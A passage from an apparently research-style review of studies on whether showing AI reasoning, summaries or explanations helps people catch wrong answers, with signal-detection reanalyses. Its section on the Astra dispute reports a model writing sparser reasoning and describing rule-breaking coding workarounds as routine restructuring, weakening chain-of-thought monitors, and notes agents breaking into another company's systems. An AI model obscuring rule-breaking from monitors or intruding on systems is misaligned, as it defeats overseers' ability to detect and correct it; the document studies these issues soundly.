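Ordinary people find raw reasoning tiring to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited 100 people online and divided them into four groups of 25. Each group saw the same five questions and answers with a different kind of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it, an after-the-fact explanation, or a short program-generated derivation that was correct by construction. Participants rated the text on five-point scales.

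Raw reasoning ranked last on every measure of how easy it was to understand. It scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.87 for the summaries, and 4.58 for frustration, compared with 2.04. The researchers reported significance tests only for the comparison between raw reasoning and the program's derivations, but the gap between raw reasoning and summaries is large. Participants did not have to look for errors, so the study shows that raw reasoning is unpleasant to read. It does not show whether people catch fewer mistakes with it. But people will probably read less of a text they find frustrating, and the third of the five conditions is that the user reads the text.

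A user who rejects an answer because of an error in the reasoning may be rejecting a correct answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, a later paper that reports the same ratings, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) trained small models on question-answering tasks and checked every step of their reasoning. Correct reasoning led to a correct answer on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect reasoning did not necessarily make the answers less accurate. The models were trained for an experiment, so the 28% figure will not apply to commercial agents, but the results show that errors in the reasoning text and errors in the answer can occur separately.

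### What a summary can do to a mistake

In the aquarium example, the agent's line "no youth price here, I'll assume $25" appears somewhere in several thousand words of raw reasoning. A summary could still include the guess: "Found no youth ticket price, so assumed $25." For most users, this is better than the original because the guess is one of four or five sentences instead of one of several hundred.

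The summary could also make the sign of a mistake less clear. "Estimated the cost of day tickets for the family" is accurate, but it does not reveal that a price was missing or which number the agent made up. Many readers would assume that the agent had added up real prices. Or the summary could omit the sign altogether, as the invented summary in the first section did. At worst, it could falsely reassure readers with "Checked current ticket prices". This is a realistic possibility, because OpenAI's early summaries of o3-mini's reasoning were sometimes wrong.

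The instructions given to the summarizing model affect whether the summary includes the agent's assumptions. Bhambri and colleagues asked for a summary of fewer than 100 words "highlighting key events and outcomes". An assumption is neither an event nor an outcome, so this instruction encourages the model to leave it out. An instruction to list every value that the agent guessed or could not confirm would encourage the model to include assumptions, though the summary would be duller.

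A summarizing model also has to select the lines that matter, and the work of Du and colleagues suggests that language models do this badly from the text alone. In their geometry example, a summary that kept only one of the two "Alternatively, maybe" lines could easily keep the one that changed nothing. Repeated signs are more likely to be included. When an agent writes 25 times that something is not working, a summary is likely to mention repeated attempts, but it may omit a price the agent guessed once. If so, summaries would preserve the signs of a struggling agent better than those of a confident one.

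Readers may not notice what is missing. Bhambri and colleagues asked participants to rate whether the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps. Raw reasoning scored 3.33 and the summaries scored 4.54, although a summary of fewer than 100 words necessarily leaves out most of the steps. Participants seem to have judged completeness by how smoothly the text read, which is a poor way to tell whether it omits a guess.

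Bhambri and colleagues measured readers' impressions of summaries, and Zhang and colleagues estimated how long summaries were, but neither group measured how often summaries lose the sign of a mistake. This would not be difficult to measure. Researchers could collect raw reasoning with known mistakes, have a model summarize it the way a product does, and check how many of the mistakes a careful reader could still find. Without such a count, no measurement supports the 60% and 40% survival rates in the earlier invented example.

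### The dispute over Astra

Both raw reasoning and summaries depend on the model writing its reasoning down, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, did so less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests described in Astra's system card, a monitor answered questions about each model's behavior from its reasoning alone. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra's reasoning was also empty or nearly empty more often.

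On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar, longer lengths, which suggests that the main problem was how little Astra wrote. Its wording also contributed. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as normal restructuring of the code. This made the workaround harder for a machine reader to recognize, and a person who does not program would have little chance of spotting it.

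Researchers disagree about how serious this is and what caused it. Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, told Axios that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face", referring to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI replied that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional and the model's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. OpenAI had expected such changes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report them.

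The argument about the cause of the drop centers on Astra's design. Press reports said that Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so allows more reasoning before the model writes anything. OpenAI disputed the reporting, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that the company has not categorically confirmed the design. Tomek Korbak, who then worked at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to its architecture or to training that targeted the reasoning text. On this view, more capable models can do more reasoning internally and write down less.

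The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability explains much of the drop but not all of it. The drop was larger than the trend across earlier models would predict, and it was concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions. The essay treats a small amount of looping in Astra as established and suggests that other changes also contributed.

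OpenAI's later research gives some support to both sides. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which are better at predicting text can solve more without written reasoning, as Korbak's explanation implies, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. In the summary of their results, they do not estimate how much each contributed to Astra's drop. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If that is right, the trend will continue whether or not anyone uses a looped design. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible.

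OpenAI's tests mostly concern misbehavior, not ordinary slips such as a guessed price, and automated monitors, not people, read the reasoning. Still, no display or summary can help users find a sign that the model never wrote. In the first section's invented example, if half as many mistakes left a sign, users would stop about 4% of mistakes instead of 8%. Actions still leave a record, and monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to quirks of the tests.

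## Experiments comparing raw reasoning, summaries and bare answers

People may accept an AI's wrong answer even when the screen shows a sign of the mistake. Three experiments published between November 2025 and May 2026 compared how people use an AI's answer when they see some of its reasoning and when they see none. Participants judged finished exam answers in one study, solved logic problems in another, and made hiring decisions with information the AI lacked in the third. Only the exam study reports separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers, so a catch rate and a d′ are available only for that study.

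### Judging exam answers that people could not check

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem, because someone who can solve it does not need the explanation. They recruited high school graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set.

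Five groups of 25 people each saw a different display: the bare answer, the raw reasoning, a summary by GPT-4o-mini, or one of two kinds of after-the-fact explanation by DeepSeek V3. The one-sided kind contained up to 250 words arguing that the answer was correct. The two-sided kind contained up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it. Participants then judged whether the answer was correct. They earned $3 for taking part and another 25 cents for each correct judgment.

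| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | 95% interval for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 54.2% | 60.4% | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | −0.20 to 0.52 |
| Raw reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.94 |
| Summary | 51.0% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.74 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.80 |
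| Two-sided explanation | 46.9% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.90 |

The acceptance rates are Palod and colleagues' own, and the other columns follow from them. The d′ values for the bare answer and the raw reasoning are:

z(0.604) − z(0.542) = 0.264 − 0.106 = 0.158

z(0.750) − z(0.540) = 0.674 − 0.100 = 0.574

Participants rejected about 46% of wrong answers whether they saw the raw reasoning or only the bare answer. Seeing the reasoning reduced how often they rejected right answers, from about 40% to about 25%.

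Fewer false alarms can save users work, even when they catch no more mistakes and so prevent no additional harm. Suppose an agent gets 10 outputs in 100 wrong, and its user rechecks everything that seems wrong. At the rates in the table, a user with bare answers would recheck about 36 correct outputs to find between four and five mistakes. A user with raw reasoning would find the same number of mistakes but recheck only 22 or 23 correct outputs.

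The higher d′ with raw reasoning could have raised the catch rate if people had stayed as cautious as they were with the bare answer. The criterion c, which is lower when people accept answers more readily, was −0.18 for the bare answer and −0.39 for raw reasoning. With a d′ of 0.57 and the bare-answer group's criterion, people would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. That is a catch rate of 54%, about the same as with the two-sided explanation. But people shown raw reasoning accepted answers more readily in general, which cancelled the improvement in catching wrong answers and increased the improvement in accepting right ones.

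### Where the paper's conclusions go beyond its table

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that raw reasoning can hinder people in detecting wrong answers. Their figures do not support this for raw reasoning. If it had persuaded people regardless of whether the answer was right, they would have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, but acceptance of wrong answers went from 54.2% to 54.0%. The description fits the one-sided explanation a little better, because acceptance of wrong answers rose to 58.0%, though acceptance of right answers rose by more than three times as much.

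The paper also measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. According to its introduction, raw reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer. But in the results, false trust was highest with the bare answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation, 43.6% for the summary, 41.9% for raw reasoning and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation. A footnote suggests that the bare answer's figure is high because people who know little about the subject cannot tell whether an answer is right when they see nothing else. People in the other groups knew just as little, so if the footnote is correct, the explanations helped them.

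People shown the summary, the raw reasoning or the two-sided explanation accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people shown the bare answer, though the raw-reasoning group's lead on wrong answers was only 0.2 points. Palod and colleagues nevertheless describe the two-sided explanation as the only display that improved both.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that raw reasoning clearly helps. The results include no significance tests, and the groups were small. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. It uses a formula by Gourevitch and Galanter, which *How to test for phasic modulation of neural and behavioural responses* sets out:

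SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n × φ(z(F))²) ]

SE is the standard error, H is the share of right answers that people accepted, F is the share of wrong answers they accepted, n is the number of judgments of each kind, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. For raw reasoning, the two terms are 0.0186 and 0.0158, so the standard error is 0.185. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.21 to 0.94. With fewer judgments, the interval can become too wide to be of much use. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* gives an example with 14 trials of each kind, where a d′ of 1.13 has an interval from 0.15 to 2.20.

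The difference between two displays is less certain than the result for either one. Raw reasoning scored 0.42 higher than the bare answer, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true difference could be zero. The two-sided explanation's advantage over the bare answer is just as uncertain. The difference between raw reasoning and the summary was 0.19, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.69. This study had 25 people per group, and the same design would need about 370 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.19.

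The figures for wrong answers are no more precise. Catch rates were almost identical with raw reasoning and with the bare answer, but the study could not rule out that raw reasoning lowered or raised the true rate by as much as 14 percentage points. The best-supported difference is that people accepted more right answers with raw reasoning than with the bare answer. The interval for that gap runs from about 2 to 28 points, but with this many possible comparisons, one such gap will sometimes appear by chance.

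All these intervals treat each judgment as independent, although each person made eight judgments and half the problems were the same for everyone, so the intervals are a guide and not a proper reanalysis. The paper gives two acceptance rates for right answers in the summary group, 66.0% in one table and 64.6% in another. The second table's figures imply that the summary group's d′ was about 0.32, not 0.39.

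### Does it matter how well people know the subject?

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the share of answers that each group judged correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
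| Bare answer | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Raw reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with the bare answer, perhaps because they only had to compare it with their own. Everyone else did slightly worse than chance when shown the bare answer, and better with any of the other displays. This suggests that showing reasoning helps people who don't know the solution and may distract those who do.

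However, the left-hand column is weak evidence. The two-sided explanation's 61.5% is consistent with 8 correct judgments out of 13, and if that was the count, one judgment would change the figure by almost 8 points. People who said they knew the solution were also the only ones who had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, so their better results might come partly from having committed to an answer first.

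Users of an agent can often check details in its reasoning. If the reasoning mentions a guessed ticket price, for example, the aquarium family can look up the real one. Palod and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility from their exam study, so the reasoning could help participants only if they could evaluate it by reading it.

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had in 56.5% of responses for raw reasoning, the lowest share, and 83.0% for the one-sided explanation, the highest, although a different model had written that explanation after the AI had answered.

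The paper's percentages imply that people accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they rated the raw reasoning helpful, and about 22% when they did not. Convincing reasoning may have misled people, but participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so those who had already decided that an answer was wrong may have been less inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

### Solving logic problems with an AI

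People usually use an AI's answers to get something done rather than grade them, and *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning displays in that setting. The researchers asked 559 people in the United States to solve ten logic problems like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each problem appeared beside a chat window, where participants had to send the AI at least one message before answering and could send as many more as they liked. The researchers chose problems on which the AI alone scored 5 out of 10, so someone who copied every answer would be expected to score 5.

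| Measure | Bare answer (187 people) | Raw reasoning (183) | Summary (189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting the AI was to use (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 29.7 | 28.8 |

Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that showing either raw reasoning or a summary would raise scores, but neither did. People shown raw reasoning scored 0.72 points lower than people shown the bare answer, a gap of about half a standard deviation and far too large to be explained by chance. The summary group scored 0.07 points lower than the bare-answer group. The interval for that difference, calculated from the paper's figures, runs from 0.37 points lower to 0.22 points higher, so the summary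 had little effect on scores in either direction.

Both displays nevertheless raised trust by about a fifth of a point and made people enjoy using the AI more. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, so the raw-reasoning group overestimated its score by 2.44 points and the bare-answer group by 1.74. Within each group, people who thought they had done well had not done noticeably better than the rest.

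In this study, participants who saw the raw reasoning were about as frustrated as those who saw a summary, and those who saw only the answer were the most frustrated. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, participants rated raw reasoning much more frustrating than a summary. The results may differ partly because a different model wrote the reasoning in each study. People solving a problem may also welcome almost any text that gives them something to work with.

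Some participants still struggled with the length of the raw reasoning. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and others asked the AI to shorten them, in effect producing their own summaries. The researchers classified participants by how they described using the chat. In the raw-reasoning group, 10% found the reasoning a burden, another 35% mainly took the AI's answers, and 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. In the summary group, 28% mainly took the AI's answers and 29% compared them with their own.

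The scores combine two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so they give only a minimum for the catch rate. Following the AI's right answers could earn at most five points, so the bare-answer group must have corrected an average of at least 1.18 of the AI's five wrong answers, or 24%. The minimum is 22% for the summary group and 9% for the raw-reasoning group. The true rates could be considerably higher, and the raw-reasoning group could have corrected as many mistakes as the others but rejected more right answers. Participants also had to find the correct option, so someone could realize that an answer was wrong and still not get the point.

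### Why the lower score with raw reasoning is hard to interpret

The raw-reasoning group differed from the others in its model as well as its display. The bare-answer and summary groups used GPT-5. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's raw reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues gave the raw-reasoning group gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open-weight model. They chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have been better at answering them. The researchers note that the models' style, fluency and patterns of error may also differ.

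The raw-reasoning group also had to press a button to see the final answer, and could answer the problem from the reasoning alone without pressing it. The summary group saw the summary and the answer in the same message. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so raw reasoning may be more harmful than they measured. But the button could also have lowered scores, because participants who read a long, winding argument and never pressed it might have missed a correct answer that the other groups saw automatically.

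Incentives were weaker than in the exam study. The researchers promised participants a small bonus for correctly estimating their own score, not for solving more problems, and eventually paid it to everyone. Both groups that saw reasoning also had to rate it after each problem, and this extra work may have affected how they approached the task.

The comparison between the bare answer and the summary avoids the problems with the model and the button. It is also more relevant to users of commercial products, who mostly cannot see raw reasoning. People trusted the AI more with the summary than with the bare answer, but solved no more problems. People did worse with raw reasoning, but the model, the text or the button could have been responsible. Finding out which would require repeating the experiment with a single model and no button.

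A smaller experiment with the same kind of problem had a very different outcome. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with an AI that was right on six of them. Twenty people saw only the AI's answer, and another 20 also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation rejected its answer and chose the correct one 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. When the AI was right, people who saw the explanation followed it 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the answer-only group.

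This is the strongest result in favor of showing an explanation, but it comes from groups of 20, and the text explained the answer rather than showing raw reasoning. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from mistakes, which suggests that one was copied in error. The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, where people shown a model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes. That was the lowest figure of any display, although the differences between displays were not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best display depends on the task. Readers can check each sentence of an explanation of a verbal problem against the question, but an explanation of a visual puzzle first has to describe the shapes correctly.

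### When the user knows something the AI does not

Users often have information that an agent lacks. The family planning its aquarium visits might know that the older child has a free pass from school. If the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the pass, a reader might notice and discount the conclusion, or might find the argument convincing and forget about the pass.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran an experiment with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each job candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants had ten past decisions to learn from. They decided whether to hire the candidate, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, first or final, but weren't told during the experiment whether their decisions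 were correct.

After 20 candidates, the researchers added a score for personality fit, which carried more weight than education or experience in the formula that determined the correct decision. The AI never received this score, and the researchers told participants so. They designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the score but less accurate than people with it. Participants therefore had a good reason to overrule the AI more often in the second half.

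| Measure | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, personality score added | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the personality score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups overruled the AI more often and became more accurate once they had the personality score. The groups that saw reasoning changed their behavior less. They agreed with the AI about 4 percentage points more often than the group without reasoning, and their accuracy improved 2 to 3 points less from the score. These differences are statistically significant but small, since 4 points over 20 candidates is less than one decision.

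The design has two advantages over the other experiments. Participants committed to a decision before they saw the AI's, so they could not use its recommendation as a starting point. They also knew exactly what the AI was missing, so ignorance of its limits does not explain the extra agreement. The brief and extensive versions of the text had almost the same effect on agreement.

Agreement, however, includes agreement with correct recommendations, so it does not measure overreliance on its own. *Beyond AI advice* uses a more precise measure. Among cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's, it counts how often the person switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Chen, Gao and Liang also recorded first decisions, but their main results give agreement across all decisions. Accuracy rose less than agreement, which suggests that some of the extra agreement was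 with wrong recommendations. Part of that difference could also come from a higher starting point, because the researchers report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information.

A more serious limitation is that neither text was raw reasoning. Gemini's original was too long for the experiment, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written as though the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they asked for a single line of reasoning that led to a clear decision, and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read something close to a one-sided explanation in the style of live reasoning. The researchers suggest in their introduction that real reasoning may help people because it contains self-checks and signs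 of uncertainty, but their instructions removed much of that.

In the example the paper reproduces, neither version of the reasoning mentions a useful warning sign. Among the ten past decisions the AI received, two candidates had identical scores for education and experience, yet the company had hired one and rejected the other. This suggests that those two scores alone did not determine who was hired. Both versions confidently explain why the new candidate resembles people the company had rejected.

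The way the text appeared may also have discouraged careful reading. The researchers displayed it word by word to make sure people read it, but at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read. The experiment therefore shows that a fluent argument for the AI's decision makes people slightly slower to use their own knowledge. We don't yet know whether raw reasoning, with its hesitations and dead ends, would have the same effect.

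### Why these results do not carry over to agents

In all three experiments, people tended to accept or trust an AI more when they saw its reasoning, whether or not the reasoning helped them. People who saw raw reasoning made better judgments in the exam study, though the difference may be due to chance, and scored lower on the logic problems. Summaries had no clear effect on performance in either study. The hiring study found a small disadvantage from text that was neither raw reasoning nor an ordinary summary.

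None of the researchers checked whether the displayed text contained a sign of the mistake. Some wrong answers may have come with reasoning that exposed the error, and others with reasoning that looked sound. A catch rate of 46% combines both cases. A better summary or a more careful reader might raise that rate if people overlooked visible errors, but would not if there were no errors to see.

In all three experiments, the AI produced a single answer or recommendation and nothing happened until the person decided what to do with it. An agent takes many steps, and a user who follows its reasoning has to decide after each one whether to let it continue. Small weaknesses in judgment then add up. Suppose a user judged each step as well as the raw-reasoning group judged exam answers, with a false alarm rate of 25%. The chance of letting the agent finish a faultless ten-step task without stopping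 it would be only 6%:

0.75¹⁰ = 0.056

Few people would keep using an agent if they had to interrupt faultless tasks that often. To interrupt no more than one faultless task in ten, the user would have to accept about 99% of correct steps, which corresponds to a z of 2.31. With a d′ of 0.57, the z for wrong steps would be 2.31 − 0.57 = 1.74, so the user would accept 96% of wrong steps and catch 4%. Real users would probably do better, because they can ignore harmless steps and concentrate on payments or deletions, and some wrong steps are obvious. Still, a d′ that seems reasonable for single answers can be close to useless for supervising an agent step by step.

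| | Palod and colleagues | Fernandes and colleagues | Chen, Gao and Liang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest reasoning shown | DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning | gpt-oss-20b's raw reasoning | Three supporting reasons, rewritten from Gemini's reasoning |
| Where they agree: people accepted or trusted the AI more | Accepted 64.5% of all answers with raw reasoning and 58.5% with a summary, against 57.3% with the bare answer | Trust of 3.80 with raw reasoning and 3.83 with a summary, against 3.61 | Agreement of 81.3% and 81.7% with reasoning, against 77.3%, when people knew more than the AI |
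| Where they differ: effect on results | d′ higher with raw reasoning, but possibly by chance | Score lower with raw reasoning, unchanged with a summary | Slightly smaller gain from people's own knowledge |
| Main weakness | 25 people per display | Different model and a button for raw reasoning | No raw reasoning, and no separate figures for right and wrong recommendations |
| Why it does not test an agent | People judged a finished answer and could not check it | The AI gave advice and the person solved the problem | The AI gave a recommendation and the person made the decision |

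## Why explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

In the three comparisons of displays, people tended to accept or trust an AI more when they saw its reasoning. Researchers explain this in several ways, each of which implies a different remedy. If explanations reassure people regardless of their content, a clearer summary will not help them catch mistakes. If people skip checking because it takes too long, a display that makes checking quicker could help a lot.

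Accounts of why explanations lead people to accept wrong answers come mostly from research on explainable AI, which tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. Most experiments in this field predate agents and used simpler systems, whose explanations were highlighted words or lists of numbers. A few newer studies test the same ideas on text from language models.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers alike

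Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering LSAT questions. In earlier studies the AI was usually far more accurate than people, so an explanation that persuaded them to follow it blindly improved their results. Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted influential words for reviews and a short argument that a researcher had written for LSAT questions.

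The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 88% with an explanation of the AI's choice and 89% with the AI's confidence figure alone. On both beer reviews and LSAT questions, the explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Carelessness is unlikely to be the reason, because participants earned a bonus for each correct decision.

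Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with text from ChatGPT. The study gave each of 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. An AI called Theta got half of them wrong. Participants saw its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three source links, or with both. The acceptance rates below are from the paper, and d′ and the criterion c are calculated from them.

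| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong (a lower criterion). Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, which could be due to chance, but the rise is almost 7 points if the answers with sources are included, and that is harder to attribute to chance. Sources alone instead led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

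Four accounts could explain why explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers. More than one may be true.

| Account | Why people accept a wrong answer | What should happen if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of competence | An AI that gives reasons seems capable | Even an empty explanation raises acceptance |
| Prior agreement | People judge the reasoning by its conclusion | People overlook errors in reasoning when they share its conclusion |
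| Fluency | Text that reads smoothly feels understood | Smoother wording raises acceptance, with the same content |
| Cost of checking | Checking takes more effort than it seems worth | Cheaper checks and higher stakes lower acceptance of wrong answers |

### An explanation as a sign of competence

People might trust an AI more when it gives reasons, even if they can't follow them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes experiments with "placebic" explanations, which look like real ones but give no useful information. In one, users had more trust in a system that recommended healthy choices when it gave reasons, and empty reasons raised trust as much as real ones. In another, empty explanations raised trust only when people believed that a human had written them. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) cites a 2019 study by Lai and Tan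 as evidence that even nonsensical explanations can make people accept more of a model's output.

The format of an explanation may not matter much. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations in the form of rules, visual displays and ordinary language, using a system that suggests which settings to try next. Trust rose with all three, though the study measured it by questionnaire.

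Twenty-eight of Kim and colleagues' participants treated a missing explanation as a warning, writing that they had rejected answers that came without one. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when Theta gave a wrong answer, from 65.3% of the time without an explanation to 27.6% with one. A follow-up question such as "Where did you get the youth price?" may be the easiest way for an agent's user to find a mistake.

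But people do not accept every explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that no explanation made people trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time, and that adding one to a classifier that was right 97% of the time lowered their trust. Kim and colleagues paired 12 explanations with wrong answers, and three of them contradicted themselves. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The three questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, but many participants wrote that they had noticed the contradictions. An explanation seems to make people more inclined to accept the AI's answer at first, but a visible flaw can reduce that effect.

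### Judging the reasoning by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) names it as one source of overreliance on AI. Someone with no prior opinion can still hope for a particular answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studies people who diagnose their own symptoms with an AI. It lists this kind of motive among four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias, the related tendency to favor evidence for what one already thinks. If the aquarium family wants annual passes, it may be less critical of a calculation that supports buying them than of one that doesn't.

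Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied this with moral judgments. Each of 800 participants saw one picture and description of a social situation, with a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and planted errors in some of it. Omissions removed a necessary step, contradictions made the reasoning conflict with itself, and hallucinations added a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants said, in order, whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

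| Planted error | Said there was an error | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement and trust rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error, though this correlation was much weaker (−0.29). Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement, regardless of flaws in the reasoning.

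The correlations do not establish which comes first. Agreeing with a verdict might make people read less critically, but finding an error also gives them a reason to disagree, and participants answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues acknowledge not having shown that agreement reduces attention. They do show that people who missed a planted error gave ratings close to those for sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust.

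Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. In 27.5% of cases with an omission, people missed it and also reported high agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other errors. Omissions were also the most common error in the explanations Park and colleagues examined from six models, occurring in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. The 39.4% detection rate may be higher than in ordinary use, because everyone in the experiment had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, and users of real products don't.

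People accept a wrong answer more easily when it matches what they already believe, but explanations also change the minds of people who start out disagreeing. Kim and colleagues' answers without explanations are a cleaner test of prior belief, because people had no reasoning to judge. People accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers, which tended to match what they would have guessed, and 67.2% of the right ones. Adding explanations raised acceptance of the right answers, which people would probably not have guessed, by 11 points. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's opposing view in 21.0% of cases and became surer of a view they shared with it in another 28.7%.

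### Fluent and confident wording

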